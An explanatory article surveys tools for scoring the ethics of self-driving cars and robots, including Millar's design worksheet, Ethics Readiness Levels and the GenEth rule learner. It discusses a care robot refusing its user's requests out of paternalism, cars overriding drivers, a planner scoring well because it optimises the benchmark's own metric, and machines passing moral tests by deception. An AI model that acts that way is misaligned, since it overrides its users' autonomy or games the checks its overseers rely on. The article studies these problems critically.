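# Tools for Scoring the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars and Robots, and Their Limits

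## What an ethical score for a machine's decision consists of

An ethical score is a number or ranking that purports to show how ethically acceptable a decision or decision-making system is. Since about 2014, philosophers and engineers have built many tools that produce such scores, or something close to them: worksheets for design teams, formulas that run inside a vehicle, functions that summarise public surveys and, most recently, language models used as judges. All of these are evaluation tools in the broad sense of procedures, on paper or in software, that sort designs or decisions by how acceptable they are. Self-driving cars are the usual test case because their decisions put strangers at physical risk and engineers have long had to express the car's priorities in numbers.

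### How a self-driving car chooses a path

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five modules that divide the work in the traditional design. Sensors such as cameras and lidar (laser ranging) capture raw data. Perception software identifies objects in the data, such as a lane edge or a cyclist, and prediction software estimates where each object will go next. The motion planner chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, and control software operates the steering and brakes.

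Older, hand-written planners show most plainly how a machine chooses a trajectory. Look (2026) built sixteen of them from textbook parts in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. One type, the lattice planner, generates candidate trajectories that differ in sideways offset, duration and final speed. It discards those that would hit another road user at that user's predicted position, then returns the remaining one with the lowest cost. The cost function is a formula that adds up what is bad about each trajectory. Look's covers comfort, speed, distance from the intended path, closeness to other road users and straying off the drivable area. Avoiding collisions is instead a constraint, a condition that a trajectory must meet whatever its cost.

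Costs differ from constraints because a planner can trade costs against each other. It can choose a path that passes close to a cyclist if the path saves enough time, but no amount of saved time makes up for a broken constraint. In practice, a penalty with a very high, fixed weight can work almost like a constraint. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that adds such a penalty whenever the probability of a collision passes a threshold.

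Look chose the weights by trying random combinations on 120 training scenes and keeping those that gave the smallest sum of two errors, the distance from the path a human driver took and the rate of collisions. The tuned weights imply how much clearance a cyclist deserves per second saved, although nobody deliberated about that tradeoff in the procedure.

Several companies have moved away from readable formulas. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the remark that "codifying human values was really difficult" when explaining why Tesla scrapped its older code. Waymo's robotaxis also generate paths with a learned model, but a separate onboard layer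 checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). So a car can have explicit constraints even when its other preferences are encoded in a network, where no one can read them.

### Everyday risk and the trolley problem

A loaded truck needs eight seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a passenger car needs three, and nobody can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do in that time. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, therefore concludes that driving continually distributes risk among people. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room lowers the cyclist's risk but raises it for the people in the car and anyone coming the other way. For Goodall, any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, even if no crash occurs.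 Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define risk in the usual engineering sense, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) measured how a car's driving changes with whose risk its planner minimises, using 683 simulated traffic scenarios. At a T-junction, the car turned left before another vehicle arrived when it minimised only its own risk. When it minimised others' risk, alone or balanced against its own, it stopped and let that vehicle pass. Over all the scenarios, the balanced setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% compared with the selfish one, and cut the risk of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The purely altruistic setting, which counted only others' risk, produced the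 highest total risk because it shifted so much on to the car. These percentages are illustrative at best, because the other vehicles never reacted to the car and the researchers set by hand how well those vehicles could anticipate it. Still, the setting changed the car's manoeuvre even though none of the scenarios involved a choice of victims.

In this literature, a dilemma is a situation in which every available action harms someone. The most famous is the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and someone can divert it on to a side track where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In a companion case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove, although the number of deaths is the same.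 These cases matter for scoring tools because a formula whose only input is the number of deaths must give both actions the same score.

Goodall objects that the trolley problem is too simple. It involves a single decision with known consequences for each alternative, while a car makes one decision after another using uncertain information about what is in front of it. Researchers disagree about whether dilemmas are useful in surveys about self-driving cars. As models of ordinary driving, dilemmas leave out probability, which accounts for most of the difficulty.

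### What four moral theories would have a tool measure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, the classic version, adds up everyone's welfare. A tool in this tradition estimates the harm each option would cause and sums it over the people affected. This is easy to compute but can be hard to defend. Goodall points out that a car that must hit one of two vehicles would hit the one with the better safety rating, and that a car minimising financial damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

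Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong no matter how good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the killing of innocents as the standard example. A deontological tool would check whether a decision breaks a norm, so it would naturally take the form of a constraint and output yes or no. But many deontological norms depend on things no sensor records. For example, one influential doctrine forbids intending a death but sometimes permits an act that a person only foresees will cause one, and it is far from clear what would count as an intention in a motion planner.

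Virtue ethics assesses what kind of person someone is and should be. A single decision is weak evidence of character, and a car has no character in the ordinary sense. The closest a tool could come is to measure the car's behavior over many drives, such as whether it habitually crowds slow cyclists, and the conduct of the people who built it.

Contractualists judge an act by principles that the people affected could not reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a reading of Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. A contractualist tool would compare individual objections, such as the pedestrian's and the passenger's, without adding them into a total.

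None of the four is generally accepted. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, records the objection that people will never agree on which theory to program into a machine, and the reply that human decision-makers disagree in the same way, yet we still let them decide.

### One choice, three verdicts

Suppose a car has two options. Option A gives a pedestrian a 10% risk of severe injury and the passenger none. Option B gives each of them a 6% risk.

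| | Pedestrian | Passenger | Sum of risks | Highest individual risk | Pedestrian within a 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | No |
| Option B | 6% | 6% | 12% | 6% | No |

A tool that adds up risk favours A, because in a hundred such moments A would severely injure about ten people and B about twelve. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, favours B, because the worst-off person faces a 6% risk under B and a 10% risk under A. A rule that nobody outside the car may face a risk above 5% forbids both.

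The rules reach different verdicts from the same facts because they use the estimates differently, so better cameras or a better crash model would not make the verdicts agree.

A rule's name does not fully specify how to apply it. Geisslinger and colleagues trace their maximin term to the philosopher John Rawls, but they apply it to the greatest possible harm and ignore probability. On that version A and B tie, because severe injury is the worst outcome in both. A contractualist would probably lean towards B, since the pedestrian has more to object to in A than the passenger has in B, and might add that the passenger chose the ride and benefits from it. The table does not include that last consideration. The 5% limit forbids every option, but a moving car has to take some path, so planners that apply moral limits need a fallback for when all paths break them.

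### Reviewing a design, choosing an action, judging a system

People use the phrase "ethical evaluation" for three different jobs. The first is reviewing a design while engineers can still change the car. Reviewers use documents and discussion, and the best result may be a changed plan without a score. The second is choosing an action inside the machine. The car's decision rule does this in a fraction of a second from uncertain estimates, and it has to return a choice. The third is judging a finished system from outside, with recorded drives, plenty of time and often knowledge of how things turned out.

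The usefulness of the verdict "both options forbidden" depends on where it is used. It helps a design team because it suggests that the car should have slowed down earlier. An outside assessor can record it as a failure. A motion planner cannot act on it until someone has written the fallback.

The most damaging confusion is between choosing an action and judging it. If a car minimises total risk and its assessor scores it by total risk, the car will get top marks whether or not total risk was the right thing to minimise. Something similar already happens in ordinary driving tests. Look notes that on the nuPlan benchmark, the well-known planner PDM-Closed selects its trajectories with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own metric. It scores 92.8 on the usual scenarios, against 90.0 for Look's best textbook planner, which has its own cost function. On a harder set, PDM-Closed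 drops to 65.1 and the textbook planner to 75.3. The makers of the harder set picked scenarios that PDM-Closed handles poorly, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it does show that PDM-Closed's lead on the usual scenarios meant little.

Waymo uses a "Driver" to drive and a separate "Critic" to look for bad driving afterwards. Waymo warns that without this separation, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both as descendants of the same underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could well affect both.

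### What a score needs, and how to check one

Every score starts from a list of options, and choosing what goes on that list is already partly a moral decision. One of Look's planning methods keeps the path fixed and searches only over speeds, so swerving around an obstacle is never among the options. In the pedestrian case, adding an option C, in which the car brakes early with a 2% risk for the pedestrian and 1% for the passenger, would change the choice to C under all three rules.

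A score also depends on morally relevant features, which are the facts about each option that the tool takes into account. Geisslinger and colleagues, for instance, count the mass and speed of the colliding parties and deliberately exclude age and gender.

Weights then determine how much each feature matters. Suppose a tool scores each option by adding the average risk per person to the gap between the two people's risks, and prefers the lower score. Option A has an average of 5 and a gap of 10, while option B has an average of 6 and no gap. With equal weights, B is preferred, with a score of 6 against 15. A is preferred only if the average is weighted more than ten times as heavily as the gap. The traffic scene doesn't determine that ratio, and Geisslinger and colleagues, whose formula contains both terms, leave the weights for society to agree on.

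Finally, an ethical score needs a ground truth, meaning a set of correct answers to check it against. For a pedestrian detector, the ground truth is whether a pedestrian was there. For an ethical score, the candidates are mostly human judgments, and whether these amount to a ground truth is disputed. An early example in Goodall's survey is the Metric of Evil, a model from research funded by the US Army that adds up the "evil" of each consequence of a battlefield action. A panel of experts rated a set of test cases, and the developers adjusted the model's weights until its output matched the ratings. A match on those cases proves little because the developers tuned the model to produce it. A match on new cases would show that the model predicts the panel's judgments.

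Reliability is the degree to which a tool gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed, such as when the same scene is scored on another day or by a second assessor with the same worksheet. A fixed formula is automatically reliable. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is named after, is much harder to secure, even for something as physical as a collision. Look ran one lattice planner and one learned planner through two collision tests from the research literature. On the stricter test, the lattice planner collided in 0.14% of cases and the learned planner in 0.53%. On the coarser test, the order reversed, with 0.75% for the lattice planner and 0.28% for the learned one. Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarser test had put its outline in the wrong place. Both tests were called "collision rate",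 and looking at the scenes was enough to find the fault. When two tests of "ethical acceptability" disagree, there is no comparable physical measurement to check them against.

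## Jason Millar's worksheet for design teams

Jason Millar, an engineer who went back to university to study philosophy, designed a worksheet for reviewing a robot while its makers can still change it. He published it in 2016 in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, the paper that gave the "ethics evaluation tool" its name. A team that completes the worksheet gets a list of acceptable design features with a written rationale, rather than a score. The rationale depends on whether the machine is making decisions that belong to its user.

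### Four machines that decide for their users

Millar starts from four invented cases. In one, the tunnel problem, Sarah is riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out and trips in front of a tunnel. The car cannot brake in time. It could swerve into the wall, which would kill Sarah, but it drives straight on and kills the child.

In the second case, Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone, has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot called C-bot so she can leave hospital early. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. One afternoon it calculates that she has passed its safety limit and refuses to bring her another drink. The remaining cases involve a home robot that tells its owner's private stories to his date to improve his chances, and an implanted defibrillator that a physician refuses to switch off, although the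 dying patient does not want an electric shock in her last moments.

Millar regards all four as what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard cases, in which each option is better in some respects and there is no truth about which is better overall. In the tunnel case, the horror of watching a child die counts against one option, and the effect of Sarah's death on her family counts against the other. If Chang is right, there is no correct answer for an engineer to find, so an engineer who programs one is making the decision on Sarah's behalf.

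A moral proxy is someone who decides on another person's behalf, and Millar applies the term to robots. Well into the twentieth century, doctors acted as proxies by routinely making end-of-life decisions for their patients, a practice that medical ethicists now reject as paternalism. Millar argues that if doctors may not do this to patients, designers may not do it to users through a robot. His principle is that "designers must not create technology that subjects users to morally problematic paternalism".

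Much depends on what counts as "problematic". A nurse in intensive care chooses and gives many drugs without asking each time, because the patient has already agreed to the general course of treatment. If the treatment changes, someone has to ask the patient again. Robot users have rarely agreed to anything so specific, so designers need another way to tell which decisions they may make for users.

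### The worksheet, filled in for the care robot

Millar sets five requirements for any such tool. It should be proportional, with more scrutiny for features that could do more harm. It should be centred on users, by which he means everyone whose moral situation the technology changes, such as the partner of the patient with the defibrillator. It should take into account that people, even roboticists, treat robots as social partners. It should help designers follow a code of ethics for human–robot interaction that Riek and Howard proposed in 2014. Finally, it should help them separate acceptable features from unacceptable ones. Millar doubts that existing methods, such as value-sensitive design, meet this last requirement. They can produce a list of ethical issues, but a team still has to work out how serious each one is and what to do about it.

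His worksheet has twelve parts, and he completes them for C-bot.

| Part | Entry for C-bot |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Find features that subject users to problematic paternalism |
| 2. Principles from the code | Respect for emotional needs, reasonable transparency, trustworthy design, informed consent |
| 3. Robot | A home helper that cleans, fetches meals, helps with medication and checks health |
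| 4. User experience | Mia's story |
| 5. Design feature | The logic that decides how much alcohol, tobacco or medication to hand over |
| 6. Designers' interests | Fear of legal liability, concern for the user's safety, some disapproval of heavy drinking |
| 7. Harms and benefits to the user | Anger, possible withdrawal symptoms and lost control over her home life, against a lower risk of another fall |
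| 8. Other stakeholders | A healthcare team that wants Mia to live normally but also to heal |
| 9. Comparable human relationships | A nurse, who meets such requests unless they do more harm than good; a personal caregiver, who rarely restricts anyone |
| 10. Possible design responses | Four options, listed below |
| 11. Technical limitations | None |
| 12. Acceptable features | Mia sets the limit, with or without expert advice |

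The four design responses hand over control by degrees:

- Designers, experts or policymakers set the limit and tell the user very little about it.
- They set the limit and explain it in detail.
- The user gets the detailed explanation and sets the limit in consultation with experts.
- The user gets the detailed explanation and sets or overrides the limit alone.

Millar accepts only the last two. He judges Mia's distress and the risk of withdrawal serious enough to rule out a limit that others impose. Because she is in her own home, he thinks a caregiver's norms fit better than a hospital nurse's, and even a visiting nurse only recommends drinking less. To protect the manufacturer, he does allow a safeguard in which C-bot could ask Mia to do something about as demanding as getting up for another drink, and refuse to serve her if she fails.

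Both main steps are open to challenge. A team that chose the hospital nurse as its model could decide that the harm of another fall outweighs the benefit of lifting the robot's limit, and so keep the limit. Millar also gives the risk of a fall less weight because Mia could hurt herself while drunk whether or not C-bot was there. That seems doubtful, because without C-bot she would still be in hospital, and at home with a broken pelvis she could hardly fetch the drinks herself. Still, the worksheet puts these steps in writing, where a colleague can dispute them, while a single number for C-bot's acceptability would have hidden them.

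Two competent teams could therefore complete the same worksheet and disagree. Millar expects this because review boards for medical research also vary with local customs. He says using the worksheet well takes training and practice. He distinguishes proposing a tool from validating it, and does not present the C-bot example as evidence that the worksheet works.

### Who may decide the tunnel case

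C-bot's decision mostly affects Mia. Millar's principle is harder to apply to the tunnel problem because one of the two people who might die is not a user.

Millar had already given his answer in a popular article, Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). It drew on a draft paper he had recently presented at a robotics policy conference. He compared the tunnel decision to a patient's choice about chemotherapy or resuscitation and argued that drivers should often be able to set the car's response themselves. An elderly driver might always choose to die to save a child, and an animal lover might choose to hit the wall to avoid even a deer. He conceded that no car could ask about every possible crash, and proposed asking only where the moral stakes for the driver are high enough.

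The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank to which Millar belonged, then polled readers of Robohub, a robotics news site. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64% wanted the car to hit the child and 36% wanted it to swerve. Asked who should decide how the car responds, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers. Millar reports this result as 77% of participants answering "No" when asked whether engineers had the moral authority to decide.

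The 77% combines the votes for passengers and lawmakers, so it supports Millar's case against letting designers decide much better than his case for letting users decide. A law that fixed the car's response would overrule Sarah just as an engineer's code would. Only the 44% who chose the passenger wanted her to decide. The sample was also small, self-selected and mostly male, with 93 men and 20 women. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) collected their reasons. Most of those given for choosing passengers appealed to freedom over life-and-death decisions, while supporters of lawmakers mentioned impartiality, democratic legitimacy and the need for consistent rules.

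Millar does not think a poll could settle the matter. Even if 99% of users preferred to sacrifice the child, he writes, designers would have no moral authority to hard-code that choice. In an interview with Carleton University, he objected that hard-coding the majority's answer would override the nearly 40% who chose the wall. That objection is much weaker at 99%, when almost nobody would be overridden. His warning has to rest instead on the medical analogy, in which a patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on how many others would accept it.

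But a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life. A reader's comment on *The Tunnel Problem*, a blog post by the philosopher Roger Crisp for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, offers a closer medical parallel, in which two patients need the same donor organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. A German government commission on automated driving, quoted in Berendt's *(De)constructing ethics for autonomous cars* (2020), similarly held that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Yet it also worried about paternalism if a car made such decisions for its driver.

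The autonomy argument seems to justify only half of the proposed setting. It supports letting Sarah choose to die for the child, much as a patient may refuse lifesaving treatment, but not letting her choose that the child should die. Defending that option requires another argument, perhaps that nobody has a duty to give up their life for a stranger.

Crisp also questions whether the tunnel is a hard case in Chang's sense. Millar would forbid a setting that swerved only to avoid males, so he accepts that some answers are wrong. Crisp finds it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer we don't know. Given that uncertainty, he suggests that the car should swerve, other things being equal, because many people think that killing the child may be wrong, while few think it wrong for a driver to die saving a child. One commenter replied that people approve of such a sacrifice because it is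 voluntary, and that few would approve of a forced one.

Millar joined the discussion to say that he had devised the tunnel problem to show the limits of engineers' authority, and that he was not arguing for owners to override safety settings for their own benefit. The objection about the child doesn't defeat this more modest claim, but it is a bigger problem for the worksheet. A team could enter the child in part 8, but that part covers only other people's reasons for limiting the user's autonomy. None of the responses in part 10 gives the child's side a say, unless policymakers happen to represent it. A team designing a car would have to revise that list of responses, which Millar invites teams to do.

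### Training engineers or embedding ethicists

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2013 that an ethicist should join the design team. They thought a little training could not equip an engineer to do what an ethicist has spent years learning. Millar agrees that ethicists are probably the best people for the job but thinks there are too few of them. Hospitals have the same shortage, and their ethicists train other staff to handle common cases and recognise the ones that need an expert. Millar imagines the same for robots. Ethicists could write a standard procedure for, say, the off switch of an implanted device, and include example cases so that designers know when to call for help.

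He also accepts that trained engineers will miss things. He argues that some ethical failures do little harm and that ethicists would miss some too, so ethicists should spend their time on cases like the defibrillator. The weak point is that engineers must decide which cases need an ethicist. An engineer who takes C-bot's alcohol limit for an ordinary safety feature, as Millar expects many would, has no reason to call one.

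Recent training exercises are meant to address this weakness. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes mock reviews in which participants play the ethics reviewer for a fictional project, such as a virtual companion for a family home. The scenarios include both obvious and less visible problems, and participants must choose the serious ones and propose technical or organisational remedies. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give the same designs to trained engineers and to ethicists and compare what each group missed.

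### Ethics Pen-Testing

Millar's worksheet begins with a feature and a user, and the team takes that framing as given. Bettina Berendt's Ethics Pen-Testing lets critics challenge the framing too. The name comes from penetration testing in computer security, where an organisation invites people to break into its systems to find weak points. Berendt's critics look for ethical weaknesses by asking what the problem is, who defines it, what its important side effects and dynamics are, and what role knowledge plays.

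Berendt prefers open questions because a checklist makes it easy to tick "yes" and move on. In a draft European checklist for trustworthy AI, 121 of 127 questions could be answered that way, although Berendt adds that the box-ticking effect still needs testing. Nearly every part of Millar's worksheet requires sentences, so it does well by this standard.

In 2019 Berendt tried the method on four audiences of 12 to about 40 people, most of them researchers. They applied it to the Moral Machine, a mass online survey of crash dilemmas. Berendt collected 27 remarks, including three limitations of the survey that its creators had acknowledged, and sorted them under the four questions. Thirteen concerned what the problem was. Participants proposed speed limits and separate roads for autonomous cars, and one asked why public transport was not the answer. Another pointed to the probability threshold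 at which recognition software treats something as an inanimate object. A programmer may set that threshold without considering ethics, but it can determine whether the car drives over a person.

Critics of a design evidently need to know something about the machine. Two participants mistakenly hoped that an autonomous car could simply stop, and Berendt had to explain that electric cars have stopping distances similar to those of petrol cars.

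Berendt concludes that the four questions suit the task, but this was an easy test because participants did not have to use them. Berendt matched the remarks to the questions afterwards, and questions this broad would fit almost any criticism. Berendt also reports that the audiences' criticisms did not overlap with the limitations the survey's authors had listed, which would be good evidence that outsiders see what designers miss. But the list of remarks shows some overlap, since the authors and one audience both noted that the survey assumes the car can recognise its victims' personal characteristics.

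The approach changes the tunnel problem. A commenter on Crisp's post suggested that the car should drive slowly enough never to face the choice. That moves the decision back to how fast a car may approach a tunnel, which engineers can work on and which affects every trip.

### Nine practitioners try a tool

In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) present a tool of this general kind for the self-driving industry. They see two earlier periods in the field, one of abstract principles and one of general-purpose methods that few engineers adopted, and they want the next tools to fit a particular industry. Their tool is an open-source website that arranges existing methods by stage of development, from design to monitoring, with a tab for autonomous vehicles.

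A survey emailed to 40 autonomous-driving companies in January 2024 received nine responses, two of them incomplete. Five respondents worked in software development, three in research and development and one in product management. All nine found the tool relatable. Three answered yes to adopting it and three answered no. Respondents asked for worked examples, step-by-step instructions and an indication of which steps were critical and which were nice to have.

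The survey's nine volunteers are too few to represent an industry, and people who answer a survey about ethics are probably friendlier to the subject than those who ignore it. Even so, only a third said yes to adopting the tool. The survey measured whether the tool appealed to people, but no one checked whether it changed a design. Perhaps the most useful result is that five of the nine said ethics came up most of the time or always during testing, but only one said so of early development, when a worksheet like Millar's would help most.

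Critics most often tell Millar that his method takes too much work. The practitioners' comments suggest that shortening it would not be enough, since they wanted more detail as well as help with limited time. A library of completed worksheets might meet both needs, because a team could start from a similar case.

### Ethics Readiness Levels add a score

Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence*, attach a score to a questionnaire. The questions branch according to the technology and its use, and give ethicists and engineers a basis for discussion. They use the score to track a project over time. They tried the method on an AI system that draws suspects' faces for the police and on an industrial robot that works beside people, and report that it led to concrete design changes.

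OwnYourAI's *Ethics Readiness of AI*, a vendor's summary of the method, gives the scoring rules. At level 0 the team has not considered ethics. At level 1 it has identified the issues, at level 2 it has worked out how they interact, and at level 3 it has resolved the tensions between them in the design. Level 4 requires working controls and, where they exist, benchmarks and certificates. A project starts with 4 points, loses some for each risk and regains them when the team deals with that risk. The face-drawing system began below zero and reached 2.38 a year later, after pilot programmes.

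The lowest-scoring topic sets the overall score, so good safety engineering can't make up for poor data protection. The industrial robot's score for compliance with the EU's AI Act rose from 1.705 to 2.705, but its data-protection score stayed at 2.300, so its overall score was also 2.300. Scores based on answers given in a conversation can hardly be precise to three decimal places.

Other scales have confusingly similar names. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) also proposes an "Ethics Readiness Level", but uses the term for the level of detail that an ethical assessment can reach at a technology's stage of development. *REBAR* (2026) rates the readiness of autonomous systems on continuous scales for being responsible, equitable, traceable and reliable.

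Adomaitis and colleagues' score measures how far a team has got in finding ethical issues and building responses to them, not how acceptable the machine's decisions are. C-bot's designers could identify Mia's loss of autonomy, weigh it against the risk of a fall, keep the fixed alcohol limit and put careful controls around it. They would plausibly get a high score for a design that Millar rejects. A designer who let Mia set her own limit without giving it any thought would score close to zero, even though Millar recommends that design.

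## GenEth, a program that learns ethical rules from ethicists

An Ethics Readiness score describes a design team's progress. Software that scores a machine's possible actions has a longer history, and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson developed much of it.

### From Jeremy to MedEthEx

Their first program, Jeremy, implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated the intensity, duration and probability of an action's effect, and Jeremy multiplied the three. Goodall suggests that a car could take the same quantities from a crash model. A 20% risk of an injury of intensity 5 would then count the same as a certain injury of intensity 1 that lasts equally long. Goodall objects that the method ignores context and sets no limit on the harm to any one person.

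The next programs drew on W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties at once, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it. MedEthEx advised health workers on whether to accept a competent patient's refusal of beneficial treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It learned from cases that experts had already decided. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes what it learned as a relation, supersedes(A1, A2), which holds when action A1 is preferable to action A2. Four training cases were enough to decide all 18 possible cases.

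MedEthEx handled one kind of dilemma with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) removed both restrictions. It starts with no duties and builds both the list and the rule from a dialogue with an ethicist.

### Six driving cases and the rule they produce

In one GenEth example, a car can take over from its human driver. The ethicist must say whether it should do so when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

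Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. If a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, for example, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), with the duties in the order above, and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist says that the car should take control. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's and stores only the difference, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), which is a gain of two points for staying in lane and a loss of two for autonomy.

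| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
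| 5. Driver goes far over the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth also copies every row with the signs flipped and uses each copy as a negative example, a preference the rule must reject. It then uses inductive logic programming to search for a logical rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

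The rule is a set of minimum values for the differences. At first the minimums are so low that any pair passes, in either order, and GenEth raises them until no reversed copy passes. After case 1, the rule has only one condition, an autonomy difference of at least −1. Case 2 fails this rule because the better action scores two points lower on autonomy. GenEth then tightens the first condition and adds an alternative. A pair now passes if the lane-keeping and autonomy differences are both at least −1, or if the lane-keeping difference is at least 1.

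When two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth treats this as a contradiction, and the ethicist has to resolve it by adding a feature or allowing a wider range of degrees.

After all six cases, the rule ranks the first action of a pair above the second if at least one of these conditions holds:

- lane difference ≥ 1
- collision difference ≥ 1
- harm difference ≥ 1
- speed difference ≥ 1 and harm difference ≥ −1
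- lane, autonomy, speed and harm differences all ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson used a driver mildly over the speed limit as a test question but printed no numbers for the case. It seems reasonable to keep the numbers of case 5 but halve the degrees for speed, which gives (0, 0, −1, 1, 0) for taking control and (0, 0, 1, −1, 0) for leaving the driver alone. The difference in favour of taking control, (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), meets the fourth condition, while the opposite difference, (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), meets none. The car therefore takes over, which many drivers would find overbearing. A single point in the coding can change this verdict. If the ethicist had rated taking control 0 on speed instead of 1, both differences would meet a condition and the two actions would tie.

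The rule also has gaps. Suppose the driver is about to hit an empty parked car and nobody will get hurt. Taking control, with (1, 0, −1, 0, 0), passes on the second condition, but doing nothing, with (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0), passes on the fifth, which has no minimum for collisions. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other, and the car would have to treat them as equally good. GenEth did not add the missing minimum because no training case set the driver's autonomy against a collision alone. A seventh case would fix this, and GenEth's help feature suggests what kind of case to add next. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule from so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system should do.

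A weighted sum would also fit the ethicist's six verdicts, for example with a weight of 1 on autonomy and 2 on every other duty. With those weights, the car would still take control before hitting the parked vehicle. Anderson and Anderson rejected such sums because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture every way duties interact. That may well be right in general, but these six cases don't require anything more complicated. Many rules fit them, and the learning method determined which one was chosen, not the ethicist.

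### The Ethical Turing Test

In the Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and the program answer the same dilemmas. The program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, but Anderson and Anderson don't define that number. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people cannot tell its side of a conversation from a human's.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. One ethicist agreed with GenEth on every question, two disagreed on three each, one on four and one on seven. All five agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. The most contested domain was refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had handled.

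The ethicist with the perfect score worked on the project. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%. Guessing between two actions would produce about 50%, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But about 60% of the questions were training cases. Those test only whether other ethicists accept the verdicts used to train the program. The other 40% test the rule on new situations, and only two of those questions were about driving.

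Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out their ethical features would raise the score. It probably would, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features that GenEth already counts. An ethicist who cares about something GenEth doesn't count, such as whether the driver has agreed to be overruled, would have less chance to show it.

The result has a more modest use. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and a panel can help find those decisions. Theirs identified refused treatment as a poor candidate for automation. But five people are too few to show a consensus, and nothing is known about how the project chose the other four. Even a real consensus could be mistaken, as the old medical consensus on paternalism was.

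Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that tests like the Ethical Turing Test are not enough to judge a machine. A machine can give the expected answers through deception or poor reasoning, and the answers alone will not reveal this. Imitating people is also the wrong goal for a machine that could behave better than they do. A program that took into account something the ethicists had overlooked would lose marks on the Ethical Turing Test.

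They propose verification instead. Designers should build the machine to represent its norms explicitly and reason from them in a way that people can inspect, so that anyone can check beforehand how it will decide. GenEth does fairly well by this standard, despite the faults in its test. It can show the condition that decided a choice and the training cases behind that condition, which reveals the gap over the parked car.

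*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) still defends the behavioural test as a sufficient condition, meaning that passing would show that an AI acts morally but failing would leave the question open. Such a test would have to be far more demanding than 28 multiple-choice questions.

### Robots that simulate what happens next

GenEth needs someone to supply the degrees for each action. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes robots that estimate the consequences themselves. Each robot has a simulator that models the robot, the others nearby and the surroundings. Every half second, the robot simulates about 30 possible next actions and scores the outcomes from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).

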